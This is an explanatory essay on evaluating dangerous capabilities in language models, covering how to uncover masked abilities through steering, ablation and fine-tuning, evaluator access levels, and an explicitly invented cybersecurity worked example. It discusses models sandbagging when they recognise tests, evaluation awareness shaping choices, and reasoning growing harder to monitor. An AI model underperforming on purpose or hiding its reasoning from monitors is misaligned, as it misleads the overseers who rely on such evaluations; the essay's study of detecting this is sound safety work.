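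A model's written reasoning sometimes shows why it failed. Charnock and colleagues point out that this reasoning can help distinguish a refusal or deliberate underperformance from a real limit. But this evidence may be getting weaker. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

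### Interventions inside the model

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a small experiment that comes close to ablating a masking pathway. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. They then asked the same questions, each with an added statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing.

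The researchers traced the errors to attention. Haiku has internal features, directions in its activations that correspond to recognisable concepts, for detecting harm and for refusing. When both kinds were active, they interacted to lower the attention that certain heads paid to the correct answer. Those heads then failed to select it. Steering against a single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, so the recovered gap was

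(93 − 48.1) / (100 − 48.1) ≈ 87%.

The steering is unlikely to have supplied the answers because it was the same for every question, as with reference-grafting. It also could not have worked by reversing Haiku's choices, since that would have raised accuracy only to 51.9%. This is good evidence of a masked capability, though Anthropic presents it as preliminary. Each question also had only two possible answers, and Haiku could answer them all without any intervention when the harmful statement was absent.

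Researchers have also used internal methods to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is taking a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses an experiment by Lindsey's team at Anthropic as its motivating example. The team steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce this awareness. A model that recognises a test of a dangerous capability might deliberately do badly, so the same kind of steering could in principle be useful in such tests.

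In an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour, Anthropic used a judge model to score reports from an investigator with interpretability tools. The judge model scored evaluation awareness as having influenced a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that such figures do not show how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. An evaluator could measure an effect on capability by giving a model the same problems with and without steering against evaluation awareness and comparing the scores.

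None of these experiments removed a memorised answer or a shortcut to measure a dangerous capability. Merullo and colleagues used the curvature edit to remove memorised text from OLMo, but they tested its effect on ordinary benchmarks.

The developers of such tools are cautious about relying on them. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to focus on explaining neural networks completely, now gives more priority to work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already monitors deployed models with tools that translate their internal activity into text, but according to Lindsey, these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Evaluators should be similarly cautious when an internal analysis finds no hidden capability, especially if fine-tuning raises the score.

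### Model tampering as a more conservative test

Prompting gives only a lower bound on a capability, because an untried prompt might do better. Le and colleagues' paper on reference-grafting adopts an argument from Che and colleagues (2025) that editing a model's weights or activations gives a more conservative estimate. Che and colleagues call such edits, which include fine-tuning and steering, model tampering.

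A prompt can affect a model's answer only by changing its activations, so someone who can set the activations directly can in principle reproduce the effect of any prompt, and can also put the model into states that no prompt would produce. If extensive tampering with activations raises a score to only 40%, an untried prompt is less likely to raise it to 70%.

Che and colleagues also found that models' resistance to attack varied along only a few dimensions. If so, a model's resistance to the attacks evaluators have tried may help them predict its resistance to others.

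However, neither fine-tuning nor steering guarantees an upper limit on a model's capabilities. An edit can miss a capability, as reference-grafting did on circuit-broken models, or teach the model something new, causing an overestimate. Overestimates are usually less dangerous than underestimates for safety decisions, but they can still lead a developer to restrict a model unnecessarily.

### What outside evaluators need

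Outside evaluators can use these methods only if the developer gives them enough access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | black-box: send prompts and read the outputs | minimal | a minor update or a low-risk model |
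| AL2 | grey-box: also see some internal values, such as log-probabilities or activations | substantial | a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | white-box: full access to activations and gradients, and permission to fine-tune | comprehensive | a step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

An evaluator with AL2 access might be able to train a probe, since a probe only reads activations. Ablation, steering and activation patching also change activations, so they would generally need AL3. The developer can grant AL3 without handing over the model's weights, by letting the evaluator send instructions through an interface that runs the intervention on the developer's computers and returns the result.

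Giving evaluators more access also brings risks. Even log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible tokens) can reveal details of the model's size and architecture. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could misuse it or leak ways to bypass its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can probably manage these risks with temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and similar measures from other industries.

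Information about the training data is particularly important in a search for masked capabilities, because without it an evaluator can only guess which questions the model has seen and which answers it may have memorised. Evaluators also need enough time. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, an outside team could try prompts and perhaps some fine-tuning, but would struggle to find a masking pathway and check it against controls. The longest evaluations in Charnock and colleagues' classification last more than 20 working days.

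### When a low score limits the risk

More access to a model gives an evaluator more ways to bring out a capability, but the developer still has to justify treating the best score as a limit. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defines a capability evaluation as one meant to produce a number that the model will not exceed on some measure of risk in a particular setting. The developer chooses the measure, builds a similar but safer task, brings out the model's best performance on that task and uses it to estimate a limit on the original risk.

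A model could be more dangerous in use than in the test if people write better prompts, build better tools or fine-tune it. To allow for this, a developer can employ a red team more capable than the people it represents. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to misuse a model. But a red team can't match all the world's AI researchers, whose published methods will keep improving. The developer therefore has to repeat the evaluation as methods advance, and can respond to a worse result only if it still controls the model.

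The other danger is that ordinary use brings out a capability that the test did not. Redwood Research considers two ways to rule this out, and each depends on assumptions that an evaluator has to justify.

An evaluator who relies on prompting a helpful-only model has to list the ways the model might underperform, then argue that its training removed most of them and that the rest are unlikely. For example, a general reluctance to do dangerous tasks would probably have appeared during helpful-only training, which should then have removed it. Redwood Research calls such behaviour unconcentrated. But underperformance on only one important evaluation might never have appeared in training.

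Redwood Research judged that models at the time could barely manage such targeted sandbagging. This is less safe to assume of recent models because they show evaluation awareness. An evaluator might also look for scores that depart from the usual trend as models grow, or for a model that fails easy problems while solving hard ones. For many capabilities, though, nobody can predict normal performance well enough to recognise a suspicious result.

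A memorised answer can affect an even narrower range of questions than deliberate sandbagging. It may appear only on questions that resemble one passage in the training data, so general training in helpfulness is unlikely to remove it. It can also hide a capability without any motive to underperform, so an evaluator who looks only for reluctance or strategy could miss it.

Fine-tuning on the capability of interest addresses underperformance more directly, but it also assumes that the cause of the underperformance is present on the training examples as well as the test, and that training removes it. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test set, training never acts against the underperformance. A random split would solve this problem with many similar tasks,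 but not with only ten.

Training can also fail because the demonstrations are not good enough, as happened with the password-locked models trained on a weaker model's answers. Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations, but it works only if the evaluator can recognise good answers and the model sometimes produces them.

Long answers add a further difficulty because in ordinary fine-tuning the model learns from text that someone else wrote, whereas in the test it continues its own. Redwood Research warns that a model may be able to tell the two apart and perform well only on text it didn't write. To address this, evaluators can build demonstrations by irregularly replacing parts of the model's own answers with human text. They can also measure both how well the model predicts good solutions and how well it writes them, since a growing gap would be suspicious.

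### A protocol for testing with ablation

An evaluator may suspect that a model fails new problems because it gives the memorised answers to similar old ones. The following protocol tests this by combining checks from the earlier experiments.

1. **Choose matched items.** Pair each familiar problem with a new version that needs the same method but has a different answer. The familiar answer should be tempting but wrong on the new version. Experts should check that the two versions are equally difficult. Divide the pairs into one set for finding the pathway and another for testing, and keep all versions of a problem in the same set.

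2. **Locate the candidate pathway.** On the first set, find the components that most increase the logit of the memorised answer. Exclude any whose removal also harms the model on unrelated problems that it already solves, because the general method may need them. This search uses the memorised answers to the new versions, so it doesn't need the correct ones.

3. **Ablate it by degrees.** Replace the pathway's output *c* with a mixture of that output and its average *c̄* over the first set:

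   *c*′ = (1 − *s*)*c* + *sc̄*.

The strength *s* goes from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which removes everything specific to the problem. Evaluators should set the strengths before looking at the test results. A steady improvement across several strengths is more convincing than a high score at only one.

4. **Run the controls.** Ablate random sets of components of the same size in the same layers. Repeat the entire procedure, including the search, on a reference model that has memorised the same answers but lacks the capability. A smaller model might do, if it fails even after attempts to bring the capability out. Any improvement in the reference model shows how much the procedure can add by itself. Also test the ablated model on problems that it could already solve, to check for general damage.

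5. **Compare with fine-tuning.** Train separate copies of the original model on a few correct solutions and on many. Do the same with the reference model. Rapid improvement in the tested model but not in the reference model suggests that the ability was already there.

The right reference model may be the hardest part to obtain. A model that is much weaker in every way may fail for reasons unrelated to the capability. Le and colleagues could compare each sandbagging model with its own honest state, and they checked that the same edit did not harm the honest state. An evaluator who does not know whether a model has a capability cannot make this comparison.

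### Two models with the same scores

The following evaluation of cybersecurity skill, including its numbers, is invented to show how the protocol could give a positive or a negative result. In each problem, the model sees a program with four marked lines and has to choose the one with the security flaw. The familiar programs are public and their flaws are well known. In the new versions, the evaluators repaired the original flaw and put a similar one in another marked line.

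Half of the 400 pairs of programs are for finding the pathway and half are for testing. Models A and B both find 95% of the flaws in the familiar programs but only 12% in the new ones. On 70% of the new programs, they choose the line that contained the original flaw. Both models seem to be recalling answers, and their scores do not show whether either can find flaws without recall.

The evaluators then ablate the candidate pathway in each model.

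| Ablation strength | Model A, familiar | Model A, new | Model B, familiar | Model B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 12% | 95% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 24% | 90% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 52% | 71% | 18% |
| 0.75 | 91% | 74% | 44% | 23% |
| 1 | 89% | 81% | 26% | 26% |

Without its memorised answers, model A can still find most of the flaws in both kinds of program. Model B fails on both. Its score on new programs has more than doubled to 26%, but guessing among four lines would give 25%. With 200 test programs, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so this score is not evidence of any skill.

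The next table gives accuracy on the new programs for the rest of the protocol.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Random ablations, average of 20 | 13% | 12% | 12% |
| Full ablation of the pathway | 81% | 26% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 programs | 84% | 32% | 33% |
| Fine-tuning on 2,000 programs | 88% | 66% | 63% |

For model A, this is strong evidence of a masked capability. The ablation inserts the same average values for every program, and the search for the pathway never used the correct lines in the new programs. Random ablations do not help, and the same procedure leaves the reference model at chance. Ten solved programs are also enough to bring model A to 84%. Taking that as its full performance, ablation recovered

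(81 − 12) / (84 − 12) ≈ 96%

of the gap. Using the score after 2,000 programs would give 91%, but some of that score may come from new learning.

Model B may have scored 32% after training on ten programs only because it learned to avoid the line it remembered, so the score isn't clear evidence of recovery. Guessing among the other three lines would give 33%, which is also the reference model's score. After training on 2,000 programs, model B scores 66% and the reference model scores 63%, so the training probably supplied most of the skill.

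The negative result is informative because the ablation cut model B's accuracy on familiar programs from 95% to 26%, which shows that the evaluators had found the pathway the model used to recall them. If both of its scores had stayed the same, the test would have provided almost no evidence about a hidden ability, because the evaluators might have chosen the wrong components or the model might have had a second copy of the answers.

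Model B might still have a general method that shares components with its memory, so that the ablation disabled both. To check for this, the evaluators also test the model on 100 simpler, unpublished programs. Its accuracy on these falls only from 90% to 87% after the ablation, so the ablation did not cause general damage, but it might still have damaged a method needed only for harder programs. The capability could also require a particular trigger, as in a password-locked model, which this experiment would not supply.

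The right safety decision for model B depends on who can change the model. If the developer plans to publish the weights, users could fine-tune it too, so the relevant score is at least 66%, even though training supplied most of the skill. If users can only send prompts, 66% may greatly exaggerate what they can achieve. The ablation result then gives the developer some reason to rely on a lower estimate, provided that tests with extensive prompting and tool use support it.

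### Fine-tuning and ablation in practice

Fine-tuning is the better default because an evaluator can use it without knowing what is masking the capability. A single training run can counter refusals, shortcuts and memorised answers, and the method works on long tasks as well as multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning was also the most successful method in the auditing game.

Ablation takes more work because an evaluator has to suspect a particular mechanism, find it and show that removing it doesn't damage the general ability. This is feasible when there are four possible answers and the model has memorised one of them. It is much harder when an agent takes hundreds of steps to break into a network, because a memorised command might mislead it at one step and a missing skill might stop it at another. An evaluator could apply the protocol to single decisions within such a task, but success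 on those would not show that the model could complete the whole task.

The best reason to add ablation is to explain an improvement after fine-tuning. If a model's score rises from 12% to 80%, the evaluator may need to know whether users who can't fine-tune the model could reach the same score. A successful ablation shows that the ability was already working inside the model, so a clever prompt might elicit it. Ablation can also expose a problem with the test. If familiar answers were masking model A's skill at finding flaws, its scores on other tests built from public programs may also be too low.

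Ablation may be especially useful when a model is better at a task than the people evaluating it. Evaluators may be unable to write good enough demonstrations for fine-tuning, but still able to recognise a memorised answer and check whether a new solution works. For instance, a program that exploits a security flaw is often easier to test than to write. Reinforcement learning could reward the model for working solutions, but it might make little progress if the memorised answer kept the model from trying anything else. Ablating that answer first could lead the model to produce some working solutions that training can reward.
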